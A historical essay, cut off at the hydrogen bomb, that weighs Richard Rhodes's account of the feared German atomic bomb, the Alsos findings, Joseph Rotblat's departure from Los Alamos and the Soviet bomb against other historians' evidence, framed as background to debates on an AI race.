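# Richard Rhodes on the Feared German Bomb and the Logic of the AI Race

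## The fear of a German bomb, 1938 to 1942

Richard Rhodes is an American historian best known for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), which won the 1988 Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction. It is a history of nuclear physics and the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Before the book appeared, Rhodes interviewed physicists who had worked on the project. *Emilio Segrè's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, is the transcript of a long conversation Rhodes had in June 1983 with Segrè, who headed a radioactivity group at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists under Robert Oppenheimer designed and assembled the bombs.

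Rhodes says the Americans hurried to build the bomb mainly because they feared that Nazi Germany had already started. This is an early case of race logic, the argument that one must build a dangerous technology quickly because a rival may build it first. People now cite this history in debates about artificial intelligence and competition between the United States and China, so it matters whether the fear was reasonable at the time and how well it matched what Germany was doing.

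### Why the fear seemed reasonable

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found much lighter elements in the solution afterwards. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with them until she fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction. If each fission sets off two more, the count runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Rhodes gives eighty doublings for an explosion that destroys a city, and by then the count exceeds a million billion billion.

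In a reactor, a chain reaction runs slowly and under control, and natural uranium can fuel it if another material, called a moderator, slows the neutrons. A bomb needs either nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, or nearly pure plutonium, an element that reactors produce.

Rhodes explained the reasons for alarm in February 2013, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Richard Rhodes' Interview*. Two Germans, Hahn and Strassmann, had discovered fission, and within a week or two of publication, physicists in several countries saw that a reactor, and probably a bomb, might follow. Nobody had reason to think German physicists had missed this. Hitler's government had driven Jewish scientists out of the universities, but Hahn and Strassmann remained, as did Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics. Rhodes says that if they had started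 work right after the discovery, they might have been a year or more ahead. Many of the scientists who worried most were refugees who had seen the Nazi regime up close and knew what it might do with such a weapon.

The fear was hard to dismiss because the Allies could not check how far the Germans had got. In May 2023 Rhodes told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, that technical surveillance did not exist during the war. Only a spy or a mole could have found out, and the Americans had neither.

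Germany's head start was probably shorter than Rhodes suggests. He told Patel that the physics was known in Germany a year or more before anyone else in the West began thinking about it. Yet in the same conversation he described American physicists repeating the experiment within days of the news, and a student of Oppenheimer's who remembered a rough drawing of a bomb on the blackboard within a week. Organised work did begin earlier in Germany, but by less than six months. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, dates the founding of the German "Uranium Club" to 29 April 1939, and President Roosevelt set up his own uranium committee that October. The Allies also knew something of the German work. The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), refers to "credible reports" that a German project existed. But they had no measure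 of its progress, so frightened physicists in 1940 could not tell whether the project was small or large, which was what mattered most to them.

### The letter and the memorandum

The fear reached Washington through Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), which follows Rhodes's book closely, Szilard first worried that Belgium, which was mining large amounts of uranium in the Congo, might sell it to Germany. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so Szilard went to see him on Long Island in July 1939. The visit led to a letter to the president.

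Einstein (1939) told Roosevelt in the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, dated 2 August, that a chain reaction in uranium now looked almost certain and that a bomb was "conceivable—though much less certain". He pictured a weapon too heavy for an aircraft, which a boat might carry into a port. He asked only for an official to keep in touch with the physicists, attention to the supply of ore, and help in finding money for university laboratories. The evidence about Germany appears only in the last paragraph. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German diplomat, belonged to a Berlin institute that was repeating the American experiments. Each fact was consistent with a weapons project, but also with ordinary research by a government that had noticed uranium might be useful.

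Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, brought the message to the White House on 11 October. Roosevelt summarized it by saying that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up". According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Department of Energy history, Roosevelt approved uranium research because he believed the country could not risk Hitler alone having such bombs. He could believe this without thinking a German bomb was likely.

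By the following March, Otto Frisch was working in England with another refugee, Rudolf Peierls. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they gave the British government the full argument. Rhodes, speaking from memory to Patel, placed them at Manchester, but they wrote it at Birmingham, according to the catalogue entry for the Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*. They estimated that a bomb would need about a pound of uranium-235. Rhodes puts the true figure nearer 125 pounds, so the error made the bomb look much easier to build than it was, for both Britain and Germany.

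Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone else had hit on the idea, and thought it "quite possible that nobody in Germany" had yet seen what separating the uranium would make possible. But the underlying data were public, so it was also "quite conceivable" that Germany was building the bomb, and a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice. If Germany was building one, no shelter would protect people on any scale. The best reply they could see was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb", a form of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate in kind. Since separating the uranium would take months at the very least, a government that waited for proof of a German bomb before starting its own would start too late.

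Frisch and Peierls wanted Britain to have the bomb as a deterrent, even if it never meant to attack with it, and they doubted that it could decently use a weapon certain to kill so many civilians. When Rhodes retells the memorandum, he mixes this argument with a second one, that whoever built the first bomb could stop everyone else from building one and so dominate the world. The second argument calls for more haste, because it requires a country to build the bomb first, while deterrence only requires it not to fall far behind.

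### "Essentially inevitable"

Patel asked Rhodes whether anyone would have bothered to build the bomb without the Second World War. Rhodes said he had wondered about that for years and had come to think the bomb "essentially inevitable", though the programme might have gone more slowly. On this view, fear of a German bomb affected only the speed of the work. Rhodes argued that fission released so much energy that good physicists saw the possibility of a bomb at once, and that every country with the industrial base to attempt one, including France, the Soviet Union and Japan, began to think about it soon after the news of fission came out.

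The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a country could consider a bomb without coming close to building one. Plokhy describes two of those countries, Japan and the Soviet Union. A Japanese officer reported in October 1940 that Japan had enough uranium for a bomb, but his superior did not ask for a study of the chain reaction until the following April. In the Soviet Union, two young physicists in Kharkiv proposed a bomb design in 1940. Military experts rejected it, and the head of the government's uranium commission called practical use of atomic energy a more or less distant aim. Neither government felt threatened by another country's bomb at that point, and neither spent much on the work.

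Mark Walker goes further than Rhodes. He finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without the German project and reports of it. Without them, he thinks, there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards. Rhodes agrees about 1945 but expects that some government would have paid for the bomb eventually, a question Walker leaves open. The wartime record supports the claim that fear of a German bomb sped up the work much better than the claim that the bomb was inevitable, which nobody can test.

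### What Germany had

At first the fear was well founded. In April 1939 the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck told the military authorities in Berlin that a nuclear explosive would give the first country to use it an "unsurpassable advantage". When war broke out in September, the Army Ordnance Office took over the Uranium Club and released physicists from military service to work for the club. In 1940 von Weizsäcker realized that a reactor could produce a new element usable in a bomb. Plokhy judges that the Germans were then ahead of everyone else.

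The Germans were also frightened, according to Plokhy. Heisenberg later recalled hearing, around the outbreak of war, that the American military was paying for atomic research, and he attributed his own government's new interest in nuclear physics to that report. Plokhy cannot tell which report he meant, since Washington had not yet put money into a bomb. Each side worried about the other's programme on thin evidence, and Germany's worry may have helped start the work Szilard feared.

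Rhodes thinks Germany then fell behind because it rejected graphite, a form of carbon. Graphite is a good moderator only if it contains almost no boron or other impurities that absorb neutrons. The Germans measured impure graphite, concluded that it would not work and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons without absorbing many. In 2013 Rhodes said this was apparently a mistake. He had not seen the reasons for it in the record, and wondered whether the physicists had failed to talk to the chemists. In *Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, he told the podcaster Joseph Walker more flatly that the Germans "never figured that out". This is the usual explanation, and *Piles of piles (2020)*, a comparison of wartime reactor experiments in several countries, also blames an error by the physicist Walther Bothe for Germany's dependence on heavy water.

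Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the German reports and reached a different conclusion. In January 1941 Bothe and a colleague measured how readily neutrons were absorbed by the purest graphite that Siemens made in quantity. They burned a sample to ash to see how much of the absorption came from impurities, found little in the ash, and attributed the absorption to the carbon. They put the figure for pure carbon at 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1; the modern value is 3.15. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could work with anything up to 7.8, so even Bothe's figure did not clearly rule carbon out.

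The measurement was wrong, but Park and colleagues show that the mistakes were understandable. German and American physicists both relied on a faulty pre-war value for how carbon scatters neutrons. Some of the boron had also escaped as vapour when the graphite burned, by a mechanism that nobody fully understood until the 1950s. Enrico Fermi, who was running the American experiments, was puzzled by the same problem of missing boron in the same month.

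German documents from 1941 and 1942 contradict the statement that the Germans never worked out the problem. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported in April 1941 that boron might explain Bothe's result, and by March 1942 he had measured six to eight parts per million of it in the Siemens graphite. The Army Ordnance Office acknowledged the boron in its review of February 1942 but dropped graphite anyway, because it thought carbon of higher purity "practically impossible" to produce. Rhodes's guess about poor communication has some merit, since Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's finding directly.

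The Americans solved it with better raw material. In the winter of 1941–42 they found that a Pennsylvania refinery produced an exceptionally clean petroleum coke that could be made into graphite, and they obtained the highest wartime priority to produce 250 tons of low-boron graphite. Fermi used it in Chicago on 2 December 1942 to achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction. By Park and colleagues' corrected figures, the Siemens graphite held nearly five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the best American product. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of every kind of coke, which its steel industry needed. After the war, however, a former Siemens manager wrote to Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time if anyone had asked. Park and colleagues suspect he meant a hotter furnace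 treatment, which removes most minerals but leaves the boron.

Heavy water was scarce. When the war began, only one plant, Norsk Hydro in Norway, made it, producing twenty litres a year. The Germans occupied Norway and expanded the plant, and in September 1941 Heisenberg received 150 litres, enough for an experiment in which his assistants detected an increase in neutrons. After that, Allied bombing and sabotage kept interrupting the supply. At the end of the war, American teams found the last German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It consisted of uranium cubes hanging on chains in a tank, and Rhodes describes it as about half the size it needed to be. Germany never had a working reactor or a bomb.

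The German army made the important decision about uranium research in the winter of 1941–42, with its advance halted outside Moscow. Its Ordnance Office said it could justify the research only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future, and after a review in February it handed the work to the civilian education ministry. Most historians accept Mark Walker's explanation, given in Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), that German officials and scientists did not think a bomb could be ready in time for a war they expected to win quickly. The scientists did not conspire to keep the weapon from Hitler, although some later implied that they had. Heisenberg's remarks fit this explanation. In August 1945, while the British were holding him and nine other German scientists in an English country house and secretly recording them, he said that in the spring of 1942 the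 scientists would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men.

Rhodes mentions causes other than error, among them Hitler's preference for rockets and a belief that no country could produce enough uranium-235. But he ties that belief to the graphite mistake, and the connection is doubtful, because the absorption of neutrons in carbon has no bearing on how much uranium a bomb needs. Mark Walker emphasizes what Germany could afford and how soon it needed results, and he reads the recorded conversations more cautiously than Rhodes does. Hahn found Heisenberg's talk of tons of uranium-235 odd, since Heisenberg had once told him that a bomb would need very little. Walker attributes much of the confusion to shock and a lack of information.

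In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, his review of Walker's book, Cameron Reed (2025) thinks this is too generous. Walker writes that in mid-1942 nobody in Britain or America had a comprehensive grasp of bomb physics either. Reed answers that Allied reports from 1940 and 1941 had already covered critical mass, yield and premature detonation, and that German understanding was not comparable. But he agrees that the difference hardly affects the outcome, since calculating a critical mass is a small part of making a bomb. He calls the chance of a German bomb "always remote".

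The dispute over why Germany failed to build a bomb affects how we judge the danger. If one bad measurement stopped Germany, the danger had been real and the Allies were lucky. If Germany lacked the materials and spare industrial capacity, the danger was small from early on, though the Allies had no means of knowing it. The evidence better supports the second explanation. Von Weizsäcker added in 1945 that Allied aircraft would have destroyed any factories Germany built on the American scale.

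### Race logic as an inequality

A simple formula shows why so small a danger could still justify so large a programme. It is an illustration, and Rhodes does not use it himself. Let *p* be the chance that the rival succeeds, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of building the weapon first. Then race logic recommends building if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Rhodes gives the wartime cost of the Manhattan Project, *C*, as two billion dollars. There is no real figure for *L*, the loss if only the Third Reich had atomic bombs, so this example assumes 1,000 billion dollars. If the chance of a German bomb, *p*, is 10 per cent, *p* × *L* is 100 billion, fifty times the cost. At 1 per cent it is 10 billion, still five times the cost. The break-even chance is *C* divided by *L*, here 0.2 per cent, or one in 500. Someone who thought the loss ten times greater would build at a chance of one in 5,000. This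 is why Einstein's two scraps of evidence were enough, and why Frisch and Peierls could admit they knew nothing about German work and still call the matter very urgent.

The same arithmetic also shows when to stop. At a chance of one in 1,000, *p* × *L* is one billion dollars, half the cost, so building is no longer justified on these grounds. For any finite *L*, the product falls below *C* as *p* approaches zero. Only someone who treats the loss as infinite would still have a reason to build however small the chance became.

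The formula leaves out a good deal. It assumes that having one's own bomb averts the loss, as Frisch and Peierls hoped deterrence would. Its *C* includes only money, not the people the bomb might kill or the rivals it might alarm. It also treats *p* as known, when in practice *p* was a guess that the Allies had few ways of correcting. Heisenberg claimed after the war that when he visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941, he had tried to let the Allies know that German scientists were not building a bomb. But Reed thinks that such a message, if Heisenberg really sent it, would probably have looked like disinformation and spurred the Allies on.

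In 1942, the German army gave up on building an atomic bomb in time to use in the war, just as the Americans, who still rated the danger of a German bomb high, committed themselves to building their own. The Americans had no firm evidence that the danger was lower until late 1944. That was when the Alsos mission, the Allied intelligence teams that followed the armies into Europe, began to find the German scientists' papers.

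## The threat disappears and the work goes on, 1944 to 1945

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, took over the search for the German bomb in the second half of 1943. American physicists had been trying to learn about it through their contacts in Europe since 1942, but had found almost nothing useful. In December 1943 Groves's staff opened an office in London. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, its job was to locate up to fifty German nuclear scientists, and any laboratories they might be using, before the Alsos mission went in after them.

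*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) follows the mission through its reports to Washington. Boris Pash, an army intelligence officer, commanded the mission, and Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, was its chief scientist from May 1944. Goudsmit knew most of the leading French and German physicists personally. He knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not reveal it if the Germans caught him.

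For six months the teams found only hints. In Rome, in June 1944, an American agent interviewed two Italian physicists who could say nothing about German progress, though one had a letter from Heisenberg that placed his laboratory in a wooded part of southern Germany. On 25 August Pash reached Paris and found Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the leading French nuclear physicist. Joliot-Curie thought the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, but in Goudsmit's judgment he had no idea what was going on in Germany. Joliot-Curie did confirm that German physicists had come to work in his Paris laboratory, so a project of some kind existed.

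Alsos got worse news from Brussels in September. Before the war, German firms had bought less than a ton of refined uranium a month from Belgium's big mining company. Since 1940, the company had shipped them more than 1,000 tons. A large bomb project would have needed uranium on that scale, and Alsos could not tell what else the Germans might want it for. Pash's men also recovered 68 tons of Belgian uranium close to the front line and sent it to the United States. Pash later learned that some of the uranium his teams recovered had gone into the Hiroshima bomb.

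Evidence of how far Germany had got came from Strasbourg, where the Germans had set up a nuclear laboratory at the university. Pash entered the city on 25 November 1944 and wired that the physicists had gone. The next day he bluffed his way into a wing of the city hospital and found six of them dressed as medical staff. They told him nothing useful, but they had left their letters and memoranda behind. Goudsmit, who arrived on 3 December, described these papers as "the usual gossip between colleagues". From them he worked out that Germany had not separated uranium-235 in any significant amount and, as late as August 1944, was still some way from a chain reaction. He wrote that the Germans were "about as far as we were in 1940".

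The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* dates Goudsmit's verdict on the German project to November, but Houghton's dates make early December more likely. The capture of Heisenberg and his colleagues the following spring removed any remaining doubt. Groves recalled in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *The development of nuclear energy in Germany never got beyond the laboratory* (2025), that none of the prisoners seemed to know much about the Allied work. Germany had no counterpart to Alsos, and by the end its scientists did not know they were in a race.

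### Why Groves discounted good news

Groves had received reassuring reports well before Strasbourg. The political scientist Joshua Rovner discusses several of them in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable*, on a later book by Houghton. British codebreakers read thousands of German messages and found no convincing sign of a bomb project. German physicists went on publishing about subjects that the Americans had made secret. Groves and his staff attributed the lack of signs to good German security and the open publication to a German plan to lull them. They also gave the codebreakers' finding little weight because they could not examine the source themselves.

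Rovner thinks this was understandable, because one possible mistake was so much worse than the other. The Allies were already committed to destroying the German army and the Nazi regime, so chasing a bomb that did not exist added little to their burden, but they could have lost the war if they had missed a real one. He contrasts this with Iraq in 2003, where a false alarm helped start a war.

That argument justifies continuing the search, and the work on the bomb, even when a German weapon looks unlikely, but it does not justify treating reassuring evidence as a trick. It is the reasoning of *p* × *L* > *C*, with a very large *L*. If silence and openness both count as signs of a hidden project, nothing learned from outside Germany can lower *p*. Rovner calls these conclusions errors, though reasonable ones. Timothy McDonnell, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that the Americans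 became confident only when an invasion gave them access to German scientists and laboratories.

The false alarm also did more harm than Rovner's argument suggests. Rhodes told Joseph Walker that Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany even though Norwegian civilians were on board. Some American bombing raids on German laboratories went ahead partly because planners thought killing the scientists inside would be "particularly advantageous".

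It is harder to establish who at Los Alamos heard the news from Strasbourg. In a comment on the historian Alex Wellerstein's article *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Groves's biographer Stan Norris dates Groves's change of mind to the end of November or the beginning of December 1944. Groves then tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working, although Norris thinks Goudsmit probably let some of it out when he came home. The historian Martin Sherwin believed that Los Alamos heard much later. He recalled that the physicist Philip Morrison had told him about analysing German supply movements until quite late. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, many of those who stayed through the winter may therefore not have known that there was anything to reconsider.

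### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project in 1944 after hearing that the German threat had disappeared. He had come to Los Alamos early that year with James Chadwick's British team. He first told his story publicly in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project". *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from that essay, says he had worked on the bomb to prevent a Nazi victory and was shaken by a remark Groves made in March 1944. Over dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was lodging, Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Soviet soldiers were then dying in their thousands on the Eastern Front, and Rotblat felt that an ally was being betrayed.

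He stayed for another nine months. He saw how much effort the bomb took even with American resources, and came to doubt that Germany could build one. But he explained in 1998 that he couldn't rule out that the Germans might find a shortcut. Then Chadwick told him of an intelligence report that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to leave.

Chadwick came back and reported that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had shown him a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy. It alleged that Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been visiting someone in Santa Fe. He says that the visits had nothing to do with the project and that Chadwick had approved them, but they broke a security rule. The agents had put dates to the conversations they invented, so he could prove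 them false. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box with all his research notes and letters disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back.

Rotblat left because the German bomb project was over. When he sailed, Germany was still fighting and had just launched its last big offensive in the west, the Battle of the Bulge. Rhodes told Patel that Rotblat "packed up and left" in May 1945 on hearing of Germany's defeat, which puts his departure more than four months too late and gives him a different reason for leaving.

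Rhodes also told Patel that Groves threatened to have Rotblat arrested and jailed. This claim has some support. A writer in *The New York Review of Books*, who had exchanged e-mails with Rotblat, reported in 2005 that security officials threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat's own accounts from the 1980s mention an order to keep quiet but no threat of arrest, and neither he nor the 2005 writer attributes such a threat to Groves. Rhodes's other claim, that nobody else quit for this reason, matches the usual view. John Holdren, a physicist who had pressed Rotblat to write the essay, says in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

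### Doubts about Rotblat's account

Rotblat was recalling events from forty years before, and some details of his account changed. In 1989 he told Sherwin, whose record of the interview is *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, that Groves had called subduing the Russians one purpose of the project. In the essay, Groves calls it the real purpose. Rotblat also told Sherwin that he had reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but according to Norris, Groves's appointment book places Rotblat in Washington on 25 February. The dinner is still possible, since Groves was at Los Alamos twice that March. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect". Its substance fits Groves's 1954 testimony that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking over the project.

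Rotblat told Sherwin firmly that Chadwick's news came in October 1944, some weeks before Strasbourg. This surprised Sherwin, who knew of no such information before Alsos found it. The New York Review of Books article assumes that the news came from Strasbourg, which would leave only about three weeks for the request, the spy file and the journey. October fits better with the British codebreakers' findings, which Chadwick could have heard about as head of the British team. If Rotblat was right about the month, a reassuring report that Groves did not yet accept was enough to change Rotblat's mind.

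The most serious challenge comes from Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown, whose argument Wellerstein reported after hearing him speak. Brown thinks Rotblat was partly pushed. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and his wife was in occupied Poland. Groves did not want people who knew how to build the bomb to scatter across the world after the war. Groves was already quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to go home to Joliot-Curie, a Communist. Sending the one Pole home would have made things easier for Chadwick. Rotblat himself warned that he had left out personal elements and that this did "not mean that they are unimportant".

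The timing suggests that Brown's explanation is incomplete. Wellerstein dates the French quarrel to December 1944, and if Rotblat had the news in October, he had already decided to leave by December. Rotblat also told Sherwin that Chadwick, fearing trouble with the Americans, first tried to dissuade him. Still, Chadwick may have had his own reasons for letting Rotblat go when he already wanted to leave.

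### Why the others stayed

Rotblat knew many scientists who had joined mainly because of Germany, and he wondered why they did not quit too. He was not allowed to discuss this after announcing that he was leaving, so he relied on conversations from before then and from long afterwards. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the theory would work. They thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some wanted to wait until the end of the war, because they believed the bomb would save many American lives by ending the fighting with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they spoke up. Rotblat thought all these people had a social conscience, but he wrote that most scientists on the project "were not bothered by moral scruples".

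When Joseph Walker put the three explanations to Rhodes, leaving out the remark about the majority, Rhodes called them "rather cruel" and insulting to many of the people there. He said the many leading project scientists he had talked to all told him the same thing. One had lost a brother in the Battle of the Bulge and believed from then on that faster work might have saved him. Rhodes said they worked six days and nights a week because they did not want Germany to get the bomb first, and when that danger passed "there was still the terrible war going on in Japan".

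Rhodes and Rotblat disagree less than this exchange suggests. Rhodes's main reason, ending the war with Japan, is also on Rotblat's list, and Rhodes grants that the physicists found the work interesting. They differ over which motive mattered most, and nobody asked the Los Alamos staff about their motives at the time.

The story of the brother supports a different point from the one Rhodes draws, which is that some people at Los Alamos had a reason to hurry that the Alsos findings did not affect. The brother died fighting Germany, in an offensive that began after Alsos had searched Strasbourg. The scientist wished the bomb had been ready in time to end that war, and for this purpose it did not matter whether Germany had a bomb project. The story does not show how common this reason was, or how much grief shaped the scientist's later memory of his motives.

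Rhodes also points to a larger hope that Oppenheimer offered when he was recruiting in late 1942 and early 1943. Oppenheimer told people that the work would end the war and might end all war. Rhodes connects this with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who thought the bomb might make large wars too dangerous to fight. Bohr did not escape from occupied Denmark until later in 1943, so Oppenheimer's early promise probably had another source, unless the people who remembered it had mixed it with what they heard from Bohr afterwards. Bohr's ideas did not lead everyone to stay, and his conversations with Rotblat strengthened Rotblat's doubts about the project. Bohr came to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West.

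Neither man's evidence can show how many people stayed for each reason. Rotblat had left on principle and may have judged those who stayed harshly. Joseph Walker suggested that the disarmament campaigns of the 1980s might also have influenced Rotblat's essay. Rhodes's witnesses had stayed, were mostly senior, and spoke to him decades after Hiroshima, when "we wanted to save lives" sounded much better than "we wanted to see if it worked". The recollections do show that people had several reasons for staying, and that one person could have more than one. CERN Courier, the particle physics magazine, adds that few people in the laboratory questioned whether to continue, although they could see that Germany was losing and knew that Japan lacked the means to make a bomb.

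### Objecting without leaving

Some scientists objected in writing in 1945, so the record of their objections does not depend on later memory. Most of them worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Fermi had built the first reactor. The laboratory had finished its main work for the bomb by then, so its staff had more time than the people assembling the weapon in New Mexico to think about what would happen next.

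On 11 June a committee of seven, including Szilard and led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, completed the Franck Report. The report argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any international agreement to control the weapon. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. Five days later four senior scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly.

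Szilard then wrote a petition to the president. The final version, dated 17 July, the day after the first test, carried 70 signatures including his own. The signers began with the original reason for the project, their fear that another country might attack the United States with atomic bombs, and wrote that Germany's defeat had removed that danger. They asked the president not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. The petition went up through army channels and did not reach Truman before the bombs fell.

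Wellerstein, in a passage that the museum quotes in *The Race for the Bomb*, thinks the project changed more than Szilard did. It had begun as a way to deter a German bomb and gradually turned into a way to strike first at a country that had no bomb. The petition supports him, because Szilard was still applying the test he had used in 1939, when he set in motion the letter that first warned Roosevelt. But neither Szilard nor Franck's committee asked anyone to stop building the bomb. They objected to how the government meant to use it, and by the summer of 1945 they were arguing about a weapon that was nearly ready or already tested.

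### Other reasons take over

By December 1944 race logic no longer gave the Americans a reason to build a bomb. Germany had almost no chance of building one in time for the war, and the Americans had never taken Japan seriously as a nuclear rival. According to Houghton, American intelligence thought Japan had too little uranium, too little industry and too few nuclear physicists, and made no great effort to check. If fear of a rival's bomb had been the project's only motive, the Americans would have had reason to reconsider it then.

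McDonnell writes that Washington remained just as determined to finish the bomb after learning that Germany had none, and that only the rationale changed, with the Soviet Union soon replacing Germany as the main concern. The shift may have been less clear-cut, since according to Rotblat, Groves was already thinking about the Soviets in March 1944, and in 1945 the war with Japan was at least as pressing. Finishing the bomb would also cost much less than starting had. The army had already built most of the huge plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and stopping would not bring that money back. Franck's committee felt it had to answer the argument that Congress and the public would want a return on their money.

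The new reasons for building the bomb were in place before Germany surrendered. On 23 April 1945, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should win the present war more quickly and save American lives, and that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, its future would be "much safer". Neither reason depended on a German bomb, so neither gave Groves cause to stop when Goudsmit reported that there wasn't one.

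## From the Soviet bomb to Rhodes's remarks on AI, 1945 to 2023

The American lead that Groves wanted to keep lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Rhodes explains the Soviet bomb much as he explains the Manhattan Project. Near the end of his conversation with Patel, he went through the countries that had built the bomb or tried to. A government might want the prestige, he said, or it might have "a mortal enemy" that already had the bomb or was about to get it. He thought fear was the usual reason, and said the Americans had built the bomb "because of Germany" and the Soviets "because of us."

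Unlike the Americans, who had feared a bomb that Germany never came close to building, the Soviets were reacting to a weapon that had just destroyed two cities. If Rhodes is right about both countries, the Americans built the bomb because of a mistaken fear, and then the Soviets had good reason to fear the Americans.

### What the Soviet scientists told him

Rhodes went to Russia in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Retired weapons scientists there were free to talk, and so poor that the twenty dollars he paid for a photograph equaled two months' income. They told him they had worked on the bomb because the Americans had it and they did not want any country to have a monopoly. They knew Stalin was a monster and still thought the work was their duty.

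Stalin had been slow to believe in the bomb. He had spies in the Manhattan Project, but according to Rhodes he half suspected that their alarming reports were American disinformation meant to make him waste money. Groves had similarly treated reassuring reports as a possible trick. A small laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov had been at work since 1943, but Stalin offered Kurchatov whatever he needed only after Hiroshima.

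The scientists also had a more immediate fear, of Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project. They told Rhodes that by 1947 they had designed a bomb with half the weight and twice the yield of the American plutonium bomb. When Kurchatov offered it to Beria, he wanted an exact copy of the American bomb instead, because he knew that one worked, and threatened the scientists and their families with the camps. They built and tested the copy first, then tested their own design. So "because of us" better explains why the Soviet state wanted a bomb than why each physicist worked so hard on it.

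These men were talking to an American more than forty years later about their work for a regime that had just fallen, and wanting to break a monopoly was an easy motive to admit. But the timing of Stalin's order supports their account.

It is less clear how much the spies helped. When Patel asked how much longer the Soviets would have needed without them, Rhodes answered, "Probably not any longer." Yet the Windows on Theory blog post *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) reports that Rhodes estimated the saving at about two years. The Russian witnesses had reasons to understate or exaggerate the spies' help, since the scientists were proud of their own design and the KGB had published a stolen sketch of the American bomb to advertise its past services. Rhodes argues that the hardest part is making the uranium or plutonium, which a sketch of the weapon does little to speed up. But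 Windows on Theory also lists a stolen detail about reactors, that a by-product of fission can absorb enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction. Knowing this would have helped the Soviets make plutonium, so a saving of two years seems more plausible than none.

### The hydrogen bomb

Before the Soviet test, Rhodes says, the two sides were roughly in balance in Europe. The Soviets had two million men on the ground and the Americans had the bomb. At first, though, the American arsenal was only a few partly assembled weapons made by hand. When the Soviets blockaded Berlin in 1948, the United States moved B-29 bombers to England. Rhodes calls this "a big bluff", since the planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

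The Soviet test of August 1949 upset the balance. Officials in Washington panicked and debated whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off a much larger explosion by fusing hydrogen. A later American test yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and three times what its designers expected.

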